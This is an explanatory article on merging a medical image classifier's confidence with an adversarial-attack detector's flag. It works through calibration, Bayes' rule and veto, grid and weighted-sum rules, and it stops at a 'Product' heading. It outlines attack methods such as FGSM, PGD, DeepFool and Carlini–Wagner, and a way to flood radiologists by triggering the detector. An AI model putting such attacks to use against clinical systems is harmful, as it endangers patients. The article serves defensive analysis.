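# Combining an adversarial-attack detector with a classifier's probability to set the confidence of a medical image diagnosis

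## A classifier's probability and an attack detector's flag

A medical image classifier is a neural network that takes an image, such as a chest X-ray or a photograph of the retina, and returns a diagnosis with an output probability between 0 and 1. Someone can change the network's diagnosis by altering the image too slightly for a radiologist to notice. An attack detector is a second program that checks each image for signs of tampering and flags it if it finds any. A hospital that used both programs would need a way to combine the classifier's probability and the detector's result into a single measure of confidence in the diagnosis.

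A classifier labels a chest X-ray "pneumonia" with a probability of 0.97, and the detector flags the image. Someone may have altered a healthy patient's X-ray, in which case the 0.97 is no evidence of pneumonia. The flag may instead be a false alarm, and the patient may have pneumonia. Or an attack may have failed, leaving the diagnosis correct even though the image was altered. Even without a flag, the diagnosis could be wrong, because classifiers also misread untouched images. The physician has to decide how far to trust the diagnosis given both the probability and the flag.

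### Where the probability comes from

The last layer of a classifier produces raw values called logits, which can be any number, positive or negative. If there are only two possible answers (pneumonia or no pneumonia), one logit z is enough, and the sigmoid function squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a logit of 3.5 gives 0.97 and a logit of −3.5 gives 0.03. Confidence is the output probability of the chosen diagnosis, so an output of 0.03 for pneumonia means a diagnosis of "no pneumonia" with a confidence of 0.97.

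For several mutually exclusive diagnoses, networks use the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

p_k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + … + e^(z_K))

Softmax exponentiates logits of 2, 1 and 0 to get 7.39, 2.72 and 1, then divides each by their sum, 11.11, to give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. With two classes, softmax is the same as a sigmoid of the difference between the logits.

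Neither formula includes a check on the image. Softmax outputs add up to 1 across the listed diagnoses even if the picture shows a cat. Testing is therefore needed to show whether an output of 0.97 can be treated as a probability. A classifier whose outputs can be treated this way is called calibrated, meaning that 90% of the diagnoses it gives with 90% confidence are correct.

The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Predictions are grouped by confidence, and the ECE is the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by group size. Suppose a classifier makes 100 diagnoses. For 60 of them, its mean confidence is 0.95 and 51 (85%) are correct, a gap of 0.10. For the other 40, its mean confidence is 0.70 and 26 (65%) are correct, a gap of 0.05. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

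Real networks are usually overconfident. *ShiftGuard* (2026) reports results on 1,000 ordinary photographs in ten classes, such as cat, dog and automobile. The network's average confidence was 0.981, while its accuracy was 92.4%. Its ECE was 0.0488.

### Attacked images

An adversarial example, or attacked image, is an image that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a classifier gives a wrong or misleading output. A clean image is one without such alterations. The attacker typically limits the change to any single pixel to ε and, within that limit, looks for the alteration that most increases the network's loss, a measure of how far the output is from the correct label. The network stays fixed during the attack, unlike in training, which adjusts the network to lower its loss on fixed images.

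How well an attack works depends on what the attacker knows. In the white-box setting, the attacker has the whole network, including its parameters, and can calculate how changing each pixel affects the loss. In the black-box setting, the attacker has to estimate these effects or attack a substitute network and hope that the altered image also fools the original. In either setting, the attacker may also know about the detector, and a detector that performs well against attacks that ignore it can perform much worse against attacks designed to evade it.

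A handful of attacks turn up in nearly every experiment:

- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every pixel by the full ε in one step, up or down according to which direction raises the loss.
- The basic iterative method (BIM) takes many smaller steps of this kind and recalculates the directions after each one.
- Projected gradient descent (PGD) does the same from a random starting point near the original image, and pulls the image back whenever a step goes past the limit.
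- DeepFool searches for the smallest alteration that tips the image into another class, and stops there.

Medical studies often also use the Carlini–Wagner attack (CW), which lowers the logit of the correct diagnosis relative to the highest logit among the other diagnoses.

Medical classifiers are easy to attack. In *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019) attacked networks that classified retinal photographs, chest X-rays and skin images with 88% to 94% accuracy. With ε at 1/255, which changes each pixel by at most about one of 256 grey levels, BIM, PGD and CW all pushed accuracy below 0.5%. Ordinary training has not fixed the problem since. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports 0% balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the classes) for networks that rely on fragile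 image features, under a stronger attack with ε at 4/255. Networks trained on attacked images kept between 57% and 74%, which is still a large loss for a diagnostic tool.

*Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) shows examples in which attacks caused a classifier to label a diseased chest "No Finding", mistake one disease for another, and report disease in normal X-rays.

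### What detectors measure

A detector gives each image a score, which is higher for more suspicious images, and flags the image if the score passes a threshold. *Learning to Verify* (2026) notes that most detectors compute this score from the classifier's internal response to the image. Just before its last layer, a network has reduced the image to a list of numbers, often about a thousand, called features. An attacked image may have unusual features even if it looks normal.

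One way to measure oddness is distance. The method in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) starts from the average feature list μ_c of the training images in each class c, and from a matrix Σ that records how the features vary together. For a new image with features f, it finds the class with the smallest value of

(f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c)

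This is the squared Mahalanobis distance. It resembles ordinary distance, except that a deviation counts for less in directions where the training images vary a lot. The detector computes this distance at several layers of the network and takes a weighted sum.

A second family of detectors measures the neighbourhood of the image in feature space. Kernel density is high if many training images of the predicted class lie close by. Local intrinsic dimension depends on how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance from the image. Doubling the radius doubles the number of neighbours on a line and quadruples it on a plane. The idea is that this growth rate tends to differ between attacked and clean images.

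Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026), in *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, test for attacks without access to the features. They add weak random noise to the image, run the classifier again and measure how far its output moves, repeating this eight times and taking the median. The noise is small compared with the image but large compared with the attacker's alteration, so the output for a clean image should change little, while the output for an attacked image should move back towards its original class. Their default threshold for flagging an attack is twice the standard deviation of the shifts in clean images.

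Finally, one can skip the theory and train another network to tell clean images from attacked ones, given plenty of examples of each.

Two rates describe any detector's performance at a given threshold. The detection rate is the share of attacked images it flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of clean images it flags. A detector that flags 30 of 1,000 clean images has a false alarm rate of 3%. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. The AUC (area under the curve) summarizes performance over all thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen attacked image scores as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

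### How well confidence finds wrong diagnoses

In the absence of attacks, a classifier's confidence should be lower for wrong diagnoses than for right ones if it is to be useful. A hospital could then use referral, which means withholding the doubtful diagnoses and sending those cases to a person.

*Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) tests how well softmax confidence identifies a classifier's errors, and whether more elaborate scores do better. It compares nine scores, including softmax. Among the others, Monte Carlo dropout averages ten passes through the network with random parts switched off, and an ensemble averages several separately trained networks. TrustScore compares the image's distance to the nearest training image of the predicted class with its distance to the nearest one of any other class. ConfidNet is an extra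 network that estimates the probability the classifier gives to the true diagnosis. The six datasets cover colon tissue, kidney cells, abdominal CT, chest X-rays, breast ultrasound and retinal photographs.

None of the eight alternatives consistently beat softmax. Some did better on one dataset and worse on another, and Bernhardt and colleagues found the same when they repeated the comparisons that needed less computation with two other network designs. Softmax confidence was much better than chance at separating correct diagnoses from wrong ones. Its AUC for errors, here the probability that a random correct diagnosis has higher confidence than a random wrong one, exceeded 0.75 on every dataset. But on most of the datasets, a hospital willing to refer 20% of the correct diagnoses would still have accepted a large share of the wrong ones.

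A toy example in the same paper shows that better calibration need not make errors easier to find. Two models make identical diagnoses, but one reports the true chance p of being right and the other reports 0.9 + 0.1p, which never drops below 90%. In a simulation of 10,000 cases, the first had an ECE of 0.02 and the second 0.45, yet both had an error AUC of 0.82 because finding errors depends only on the order of the confidences. Calibration still matters when a physician takes a reported "0.97" literally, because it depends on the values themselves.

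Diagnosis is harder when the images come from a new source. *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger, 2023) examines silent failures, which are wrong diagnoses made with high confidence. For chest X-rays, the error rate with softmax confidence, averaged over every possible cutoff for referral, was 15.3% on familiar data and 23.1% on X-rays from a source absent from training. Applying dropout to the softmax score lowered these rates slightly, to 14.9% and 22.1%, but no score was reliable across all four medical tasks in the study.

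More recent results are much the same. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, ran two networks on chest X-rays from the training hospital and from two outside sites, in California and Hanoi. For positive findings, the distance between the network's output and its decision threshold separated correct findings from false ones with an AUC of 0.61 to 0.69. Keeping only the more confident half of these findings lowered the share that were false by 6 to 14 percentage points. Though modest, this was the most reliable error signal in the study. Adding a measure of where in the chest the network's evidence lay brought almost no improvement.

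### How well detectors find attacks

The detector results look far better at first sight. After successfully attacking their three classifiers, Ma and colleagues trained and tested detectors on the correctly classified images and their attacked versions. A detector based on kernel density had an AUC above 0.99 for all four attacks (FGSM, BIM, PGD and CW) on all three kinds of image. One trained on the raw features stayed above 0.98. A detector based on local intrinsic dimension was less reliable, and its AUC fell to 0.65 for FGSM on skin images. Detectors of this sort often score below 0.80 against some of the same attacks on ordinary photographs, so medical images appeared easier to defend as well as easier to attack. A detector trained on FGSM or PGD alone also recognised the other attacks perfectly.

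Ma and colleagues attribute the easy detection of attacks on medical images to the rather simple features these images produce, which are active in only a small part of the network's internal map, so even a small distortion stands out. In medical images, the attack moved the network's attention from the lesion to regions irrelevant to the diagnosis, whereas in an ordinary photograph of a cat, attention moved from the ear to the face and so stayed on the cat. They also warn that an attacker who concentrated on the diseased region might produce features that look normal, and the attack would then no longer be easy to detect.

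There are also two smaller reasons for caution. The chest X-ray classifier had 94% accuracy but an AUC of only 0.61 for telling diseased from healthy on clean images. This suggests that most of the data came from one class and that the network had learned little about the disease. The detector test on skin images used only 107 original images.

Later experiments show that the near-perfect scores drop when the alterations are small. Joel, Avesta and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models*, trained five detectors on CT, mammography and brain MRI and varied the size of the alteration. At an alteration size (ε) of 0.004, their best network distinguished clean from PGD-attacked images with 100% accuracy on CT and mammograms and 90% on MRI. Detection was worse for smaller alterations, but Joel and colleagues point out that these also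 change fewer diagnoses.

DeepFool, which aims for the smallest change that works, is a natural test of this weakness. Uwimana and Senanayake (2021), in *Out of Distribution Detection and Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, applied the Mahalanobis detector to malaria cell images and report AUCs above 0.99 for FGSM, BIM and CW but 0.84 for DeepFool. (They print identical AUCs for two different networks, so at least one row is probably a copying error, though their other measures also show DeepFool as the hardest to detect.)

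The noise test of Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska seems to work better here. Across three network designs and three kinds of image (chest X-ray, brain MRI and retina), it caught 95.4% of DeepFool images, and 94.8% of attacked images overall at a false alarm rate of 3.0%. These averages leave out attacks that failed to change the diagnosis. When the researchers included failed attacks, for one network on the full chest X-ray test set, the detection rate was 86.1%. Security staff who want to know whether someone has tampered with the hospital's images need the 86.1% figure, but a physician cares less about a missed attack that didn't change the diagnosis.

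Detectors outside medicine can also recognize attacks they were not trained on. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports strong results on ordinary photographs for a detector trained only on PGD and tested on four other attacks.

### Why neither signal is enough

Distrusting low probabilities is not a reliable substitute for the detector, because the probability comes from the same network that the attacker is manipulating. An attacker who can push a logit from −3.5 to 3.5 has turned a confident "no pneumonia" into an equally confident "pneumonia", and a rule that refers only doubtful cases will not refer the image. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) found that confidence was worse than guessing at spotting PGD images, because the attack had raised the classifier's confidence in them.

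Relying on the flag alone fails for a different reason. The detector only checks whether someone has altered the image, so even a perfect detector would leave the classifier's ordinary mistakes in place. In the CT experiment by Joel and colleagues, the classifier was right 50.6% of the time on an even mix of clean and attacked scans. After the detector removed the images it flagged, accuracy rose to 75.6%, about the same as the classifier's 75.4% on clean scans before any attack. The detector had undone nearly all the damage, but about one in four of the remaining diagnoses was still wrong.

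At the two outside sites in the chest X-ray study by Chapagai and colleagues, between 47% and 63% of the classifier's positive findings were false, even though nobody had attacked the images. Panels of radiologists had determined the correct labels.

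## The chance that a diagnosis is correct, given both signals

A physician who sees a diagnosis with a confidence of 0.97 and a flag wants to know how often such diagnoses turn out to be right. Written as a probability, this is

P(correct | confidence, flag)

The vertical bar means "given", and "correct" means that the diagnosis the classifier chose is the true one. For unflagged diagnoses, the corresponding probability is P(correct | confidence, no flag). A hospital could in principle estimate both probabilities by collecting old diagnoses with a confidence near 0.97, separating the flagged from the unflagged, and working out what fraction of each group was correct. But the collection would need to contain the same proportion of attacked images as the hospital's future images, and nobody knows that proportion.

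### Correctness, attack and disease

The chance that a diagnosis is correct differs from the chance that the image was not attacked, because attacks can fail and classifiers misread many clean images. When Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska attacked images that their networks had diagnosed correctly, FGSM changed the diagnosis in only 71% of cases, while PGD and BIM changed it in 93% to 100%. A table of earlier medical experiments in *Auto encoder-based defense mechanism against popular adversarial attacks in deep learning* includes an attack on an X-ray classifier that succeeded two-thirds of the time. Some attackers may not need a wrong diagnosis. Babuc, in *DAPHne* (2026), also considers attackers who only want to lower the classifier's confidence.

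Older papers outside medicine differ in how they count failed attacks. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) counts them separately from both successful attacks and clean images, because detecting a failed attack gives early warning of an attacker. For a physician, the same flag casts doubt on a correct diagnosis. *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks* (2019) uses a joint success rate, which counts only attacks that both change the prediction and evade the detector. This is closer to what a physician cares about, but it leaves out the classifier's mistakes on images that weren't attacked.

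A score that detects attacks well can still be mediocre at detecting the classifier's errors. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* tests a score that measures how stable a prediction is under six mild changes to the image, such as blurring. On photographs attacked with PGD, the score separated clean from attacked images with an AUC of 0.83, against 0.37 for softmax confidence. On clean images (three sets of photographs and one of retinal scans), confidence was better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.88 against 0.82 for the stability score.

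The chance that a diagnosis is correct differs from the probability of disease. If there are only two possible diagnoses and the classifier answers "pneumonia", the chance that it is correct is also the chance of pneumonia. If it answers "no pneumonia", the chance of pneumonia is one minus the chance that it is correct. With more than two possible diagnoses, the chance that the answer is correct doesn't determine the probability of each alternative. If "pneumonia" has a 22% chance of being correct, a physician still doesn't know how to divide the other 78% among tuberculosis, a tumour and a healthy lung.

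### Splitting the cases into clean and attacked

Every image is either clean or attacked, so the correct diagnoses among the flagged ones come from two groups. The overall chance of being correct is the average of the accuracies in the two groups, weighted by how common each group is:

P(correct | c, flag) = P(clean | c, flag) × P(correct | clean, c, flag) + P(attacked | c, flag) × P(correct | attacked, c, flag)

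Here c is the confidence. The equation is exact, but it has too many unknowns to be useful. One simplification is to suppose that the flag reveals nothing further about the diagnosis once we know whether the image is clean or attacked. The accuracies then depend only on the confidence:

P(correct | c, flag) = P(clean | c, flag) × (accuracy on clean images at c) + P(attacked | c, flag) × (accuracy on attacked images at c)

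If the classifier is calibrated on clean images, 97% of its diagnoses of them at a confidence of 0.97 are correct. If every diagnosis of an attacked image is wrong, the chance that a diagnosis at this confidence is correct is 0.97 times the chance that the image is clean.

That chance depends on the attack share s, the fraction of incoming images that someone has attacked. It also depends on the detection rate d and the false alarm rate f. An image is attacked and flagged with probability s × d, and clean and flagged with probability (1 − s) × f. Bayes' rule divides the first of these by the total:

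P(attacked | flag) = s × d / (s × d + (1 − s) × f)

For unflagged images, 1 − d replaces d and 1 − f replaces f. The formula leaves out the confidence, which requires two further assumptions. Attacks must be as common at a confidence of 0.97 as at any other, and the flag must be independent of the confidence both among clean images and among attacked ones.

The noise test of Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska had an average detection rate of 94.8% and an average false alarm rate of 3.0%. If 1% of 100,000 images are attacked and the classifier gives every image a confidence of 0.97, the test would flag 948 of the 1,000 attacked images and 2,970 of the 99,000 clean ones. About three-quarters of the 3,918 flagged images would therefore be clean. If the classifier is right on 97% of those and wrong on every attacked image, about 2,881 of the flagged images would be diagnosed correctly, so the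 chance that a flagged image's diagnosis is correct is about 0.74.

The same calculation for other attack shares gives:

| Attack share | Chance that a flagged image is attacked | Chance that a flagged diagnosis is correct | Chance that an unflagged diagnosis is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.03 | 0.94 | 0.970 |
| 1% | 0.24 | 0.74 | 0.969 |
| 10% | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.964 |
| 50% | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.921 |

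The detector, the classifier and the two signals are the same in every row. A flagged diagnosis with 0.97 confidence can therefore be almost certainly correct or probably wrong, depending on the attack share, and the image and the two programs' outputs are not enough to tell which. Any rule that turns a flag into "low confidence" or "do not use" assumes something about the attack share, even if the assumption is unstated.

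The last row matters because researchers often test detectors on equal numbers of clean and attacked images, as Joel and colleagues did with their CT scans. In such a test, a flag is nearly always right. A hospital that assumed its flags were equally reliable would discard many correct diagnoses if attacks on its images were rare.

Whatever the attack share, a flag multiplies the odds of an attack by d/f = 0.948/0.030, or about 32. If the odds were 1 to 999 before the flag, they are about 1 to 32 after it, so the image is still probably clean. The absence of a flag divides the odds by about 19. This has little effect when the odds were already small, so the last column of the table barely changes until the attack share becomes very large.

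### Why a good detector still gives so many false alarms

When attacks are rare, a flag from a detector with a 3% false alarm rate can be wrong far more than 3% of the time. Expecting it to be right about 97% of the time, as most people would, is the base rate fallacy, which *Addressing the Pitfalls of Image-Based Structural Health Monitoring* (2024) describes as giving too little weight to how rare an event is compared with the specific evidence at hand. The same mistake has a long history in computer security. In *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, Erbacher (2022) revisits Stefan Axelsson's 2000 argument about detecting intruders in computer networks and complains that researchers still lack a clear idea of how low a "low" false alarm rate has to be.

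*Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) retells Axelsson's example of a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000 and a test for it with a false-positive rate of 1%. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1 in 100 chance of having the disease. The paper also describes a detector for malicious computer commands that produced far more false alarms than its developers had expected. They later traced the excess to the base rate.

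Reducing false alarms improves the detector but makes a flagged diagnosis less likely to be correct, because a smaller share of the flagged images is clean. If the false alarm rate in the example fell from 3% to 1%, with an attack share of 1%, the chance that a flagged diagnosis was correct would drop from 0.74 to 0.50. *Feature Squeezing* sets its threshold so that the detector flags at most 5% of clean images, on the grounds that most real inputs are harmless. At a 5% rate, the chance would be 0.81. A physician who moves between two hospitals with different detectors should therefore not interpret their flags in the same way, even if attacks are equally common at both.

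### The same split for unfamiliar images

Researchers have worked out a close relative of this calculation for out-of-distribution images, meaning images unlike anything the classifier learned to recognise. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, start from a stream x of images in which some are familiar and some are not:

p(x) = p(x | familiar) × p(familiar) + p(x | unfamiliar) × p(unfamiliar)

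Bayes' rule then gives the chance that a particular image is familiar:

p(familiar | x) = p(x | familiar) × p(familiar) / p(x)

This is the same calculation as for yes-or-no flags, except that the detector can give every image a different value of p(familiar | x) instead of sorting images into two groups.

They go on to ask what the highest class probability means in a network that has learned to deal with unfamiliar images. The answer depends on the training. One method adds an extra "none of the above" class for such images. With ideal training, the highest probability among the K ordinary classes is then

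s₂(x) = p(familiar | x) × max_k p(k | x, familiar)

The second factor is the ordinary confidence, so s₂ is the confidence multiplied by the chance that the image is familiar. Another method, called outlier exposure, trains the network to give all K classes the same probability on unfamiliar images. Its highest probability is

s₃(x) = p(familiar | x) × max_k p(k | x, familiar) + (1 − p(familiar | x)) / K

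If we replace "familiar" with "clean", s₂ is the formula from the worked example, in which every attacked diagnosis is wrong. The mixture gives s₃ instead if the classifier is right on attacked images with probability 1/K, the same as guessing at random among K diagnoses. With two diagnoses and an attack share of 1%, using s₃ instead of s₂ would raise the confidence in the flagged diagnosis from 0.74 to 0.86. Spreading the probability evenly is a reasonable way to express ignorance about unfamiliar images, but it usually gives too much confidence for attacked ones, because a competent attacker makes the classifier do much worse than guessing.

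Bitterwolf and colleagues tested these scores on ordinary photographs, with each threshold set to accept 95% of the familiar images. When the unfamiliar photographs came from a closely related collection, one network's estimate of p(familiar | x) accepted 77.5% of them and s₂ accepted 58.8%. Averaged over five combinations of datasets, however, the rates were 18.9% and 18.4% respectively. The researchers recommend s₂ as the safest choice when nobody knows what kind of unfamiliar image to expect. These experiments measure how well a score separates unfamiliar images from familiar ones, so they are only indirect evidence of how well it predicts a correct diagnosis.

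Their mathematics also shows why a paper on detectors can leave out the attack share. Changing p(familiar) changes every value of p(familiar | x) but not the order of the images, and the AUC depends only on the order. The order can change once p(familiar | x) is multiplied by the classifier's confidence. Suppose a flagged diagnosis has a confidence of 0.97 and an unflagged one has a confidence of 0.80. At an attack share of 0.1%, the flagged diagnosis is more likely to be correct (0.94 against 0.80), but at 1% the unflagged one is (0.80 against 0.74). The order switches at a share of about 0.7%, so a hospital that can refer only one of these two patients to a radiologist has to estimate the attack share before it can choose.

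### An attacker can choose when to strike

A serious objection to this calculation is that it treats the attack share like the prevalence of a disease, which usually changes slowly and doesn't react to the test. Attackers can wait for months and then alter every scan that arrives on one morning. They can also choose which wrong diagnosis to cause. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska give the example of someone altering a scan of a malignant tumour so that the classifier labels it benign. If that is the only kind of attack at a hospital, the attack share is zero among "malignant" results and above zero among "benign" ones. It is therefore unclear in what sense a hospital has an attack share at all.

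An average over time can be useless because it may not hold on any single day. Suppose that 1% of a hospital's images over a year are attacked, and that they all arrive on 2% of the days, when they make up half of all images. Flagged diagnoses with a confidence of 0.97 are correct 74% of the time over the whole year, as before, but only 3% of the time on days with attacks and 97% of the time on all other days.

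One response is to estimate the current attack share from the flags themselves. The detector should flag a fraction r = s × d + (1 − s) × f of all images, which rearranges to

s = (r − f) / (d − f)

If the detector normally flags 3% of images and this week it flagged 4%, the estimated share of attacked images is about 1.1%. On the bad days described in the previous paragraph, it would flag 49% of images, which would be obvious. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* mentions similar methods for the related problem of re-estimating the mix of diagnoses without labels when that mix changes.

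This estimate of the attack share can reveal a wave of attacks but not an isolated one. With a 3% false alarm rate, a department that processes 200 images a day would expect about six false alarms, give or take two or three, so one extra flag from an attack on a single patient would go unnoticed. The estimate also depends heavily on the false alarm rate. If a new scanner raised that rate to 4%, a formula that still used 3% would give an attack share of 1.1% even with no attacks.

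The other response is to report a range instead of a single number. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), which studies detectors for prompt injection (text planted to hijack a language model), treats the miss rate and the false alarm rate as properties of the detector that do not change with the share of attacks. The risk in actual use depends on that share, so practitioners have to calculate it from their local share. In the medical example, for attack shares between 0.1% and 10%, the report would give a probability of 0.96 to 0.97 that an unflagged diagnosis is correct, and 0.22 to 0.94 that a flagged one is.

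I think that this reply succeeds for unflagged diagnoses.

The chance that an unflagged diagnosis is correct stays at or above 0.90 until the attack share exceeds about 59%, so a hospital can be very unsure about the share and still trust these diagnoses. For flagged diagnoses, the range of possible values is so wide that it mostly reflects uncertainty about the share. Assuming the worst case doesn't help either, because at an attack share of 100% every diagnosis is wrong, flagged or not. A useful worst case needs an upper limit on the share, which somebody has to choose.

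The high probability that an unflagged diagnosis is correct also depends on the detector catching 94.8% of attacks. If attackers could evade the detector completely and 10% of images were attacked, that probability would be 0.87.

### What the example assumes

The numbers in the table rest on six assumptions besides the attack share. Most of them fail to some degree in practice.

- Diagnoses of clean images with a confidence of 0.97 are right 97% of the time. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* reports an ECE between 0.115 and 0.167 for seven networks on retinal scans. About 47% of the training scans were normal, while the test set had equal numbers of all four diagnoses, and a shift of this kind can distort a classifier's probabilities. If the true accuracy at 0.97 were 0.85, no unflagged diagnosis at that confidence could have more than an 85%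 chance of being correct.

- Every attacked diagnosis is wrong. This is true by construction for the 94.8% detection rate, which leaves out failed attacks, so the attack share in the table is the share of successful attacks. To count failed attacks as well, we could use the 86.1% rate that Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska measured with failures included, and let 29% of attacked diagnoses be correct, as with FGSM. At an attack share of 1%, a flagged diagnosis would then be correct with a probability of roughly 0.82.

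- The detection rate and the false alarm rate are the same in the hospital as in the experiment. *PASA* (2024), which tests detectors on ordinary photographs, warns that a threshold chosen to give a certain false alarm rate on one set of images is very unlikely to give the same rate on another. Detection varies with the attack too. A detector that Pandey and Merill built for medical images was 95% accurate against one kind of attack and 72% accurate against PGD. Nor can the detection rate be set separately from the accuracy on attacked images: the attacks that did more damage in the tests by Joel and colleagues were also easier to detect, so detection tends to rise as that accuracy falls.

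- Attacks are as common among diagnoses with a confidence of 0.97 as among all the others. PGD often raises confidence, which would concentrate attacked images at the top of the scale. If attacked images were twice as likely as clean ones to have a confidence of 0.97, an overall attack share of 1% would mean a share of 2% at that confidence, and the flagged diagnosis would fall from 0.74 to 0.59.

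- The detector's two rates are the same at every confidence. They were not in the chest X-ray results of Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska.

- Among clean images with the same confidence, the classifier is right as often on the flagged ones as on the unflagged ones. This seems to be the safest of the six, at least for detectors that disturb the image and watch the output. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* compares clean images whose top two logits were equally far apart, and finds that the size of the shift in the logits separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of only 0.515. It also proves the general rule behind this: if the shift is independent of correctness once the logits are known, then no score that adds the shift to the logits can find errors better than the best score based on the logits alone.

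## Rules that merge two scores into one

A hospital needs a rule for handling flagged diagnoses even if it cannot estimate what share of its images have been attacked, and so cannot work out how often those diagnoses are correct. The simplest rules need only a threshold or a small table. More complex rules need a weight, a probability or a set of labelled attacks, and most of them let a high classifier probability offset some evidence of an attack from the detector.

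### Veto and grid

Under a veto rule, the system sends every image the detector flags to a person and reports the classifier's confidence unchanged for all others. The hospital only has to choose the detector's threshold.

A veto makes sense if a flagged diagnosis would be too unreliable to use even at the highest confidence. Suppose that a hospital wants to refer every diagnosis with less than an 80% chance of being correct, that every attacked diagnosis is wrong, and that the detector has the rates from Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska's noise test (94.8% detection, 3.0% false alarms). If 1% of images are attacked, only 76% of flagged images are clean. A flagged diagnosis then has at most a 76% chance of being correct, even at a confidence of 1, so the hospital should refer them all. If 0.1% of images are attacked, 97% of flagged images are clean, and a veto would refer flagged diagnoses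 that are good enough to use, namely those with a confidence above about 0.83. Under these assumptions, a veto makes sense only when more than about 0.8% of images are attacked.

With a veto, an attacker could also send most of a day's scans to the radiologists without changing any diagnosis, by making harmless alterations that trigger the detector. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) object in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* that earlier work on classifiers with a reject option did not penalize rejecting an altered image, even one the classifier could have got right. In their example, a classifier trained to be unsure about altered images rejected only 1.82% of clean handwritten digits, but alterations a twentieth of the size allowed in the test could make it reject 99.3% of the digits.

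One approach is to make the penalty for rejecting an image shrink as the alteration grows, such as 1 − r/ε for an alteration of size r. Rejecting a clean image then carries the same penalty as a wrong answer, and rejecting one altered to the full limit ε carries none. This only partly fits a hospital, where a referral takes the same amount of a radiologist's time however large the alteration was.

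A grid is less drastic. It assigns a confidence level to each combination of flag and confidence band, for example:

| | Confidence of 0.90 or more | Confidence below 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Not flagged | high | low |
| Flagged | low | do not use |

A veto is roughly a grid whose bottom row is all "do not use". A grid can also express patterns that a simple formula can't. PGD attacks often raise the classifier's confidence, so a flagged diagnosis at 0.999 may deserve less trust than one at 0.85. A grid with a third column could give the 0.999 diagnosis a lower trust level.

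The cells are hard to fill in. A detector with a 3% false alarm rate flags about 30 of 1,000 clean test images, or 15 per cell if they split evenly between the two bands. If 12 of the 15 diagnoses in a cell are correct, the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 52% to 96%. Adding bands leaves fewer cases in each. These figures also cover only clean images, so the hospital would still have to guess how many attacked ones to add. A grid also makes the level jump at the boundary between bands. With a boundary at 0.9, confidences of 0.899 and 0.901 get different levels, while 0.901 and 0.999 get the same one.

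### Weighted sum

A weighted sum lowers the confidence c in proportion to the detector score u:

combined score = c − w × u

Babuc's DAPHne applies a rule of this kind to medical images. The hospital has to choose the weight w. It also has to put the detector score on a suitable scale, because a Mahalanobis distance can be in the hundreds while a confidence never exceeds 1.

The weight w sets how much the detector's score u lowers the confidence, and it is the same for every image. If u lies between 0 and 1 and w is 0.2, the detector can never subtract more than 0.2, so a diagnosis with a confidence of 1 always keeps a combined score of at least 0.8. A larger weight would let the detector subtract more, but because detector scores also vary among clean images, it would reorder ordinary diagnoses that the confidence had ranked fairly well. Xia and Bouganis (2022) make this objection for unfamiliar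 images in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*. They argue that a weighted sum can catch more of these images only by losing much of its ability to separate right answers from wrong ones.

Four invented images show how the simple rules differ. The detector flags any image that scores 0.5 or more, and the grid is the one above. The weighted sum uses w = 0.2. A combined score of 0.80 or more counts as high confidence, 0.50 to 0.80 as low, and anything less as "do not use".

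| Image | Confidence | Detector score | Flagged | Veto | Grid | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.97 | 0.1 | no | report 0.97 | high | 0.95, high |
| B | 0.97 | 0.6 | yes | refer | low | 0.85, high |
| C | 0.72 | 0.2 | no | report 0.72 | low | 0.68, low |
| D | 0.62 | 0.9 | yes | refer | do not use | 0.44, do not use |

The three rules give broadly similar results for A, C and D, but each treats B, the confident diagnosis of a suspicious image, differently. The best treatment of B depends on the share of images that are attacked, so no rule is right in general. With the rates from the noise test, the weighted sum's "high" suits an attack share of 0.1%, where 94% of B diagnoses are correct. The grid's "low" suits 1%, where 74% are correct, and the veto suits 10%, where 22% are correct.

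The rules also respond differently to changes in the detector score. If B's detector score fell from 0.6 to 0.4, the veto would report the full 0.97 instead of referring the image, and the grid would move from low to high, but the weighted sum would rise only from 0.85 to 0.89. If the score rose to 1 instead, the veto and the grid would not change, but the weighted sum would drop to 0.77, which counts as low.

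### Product

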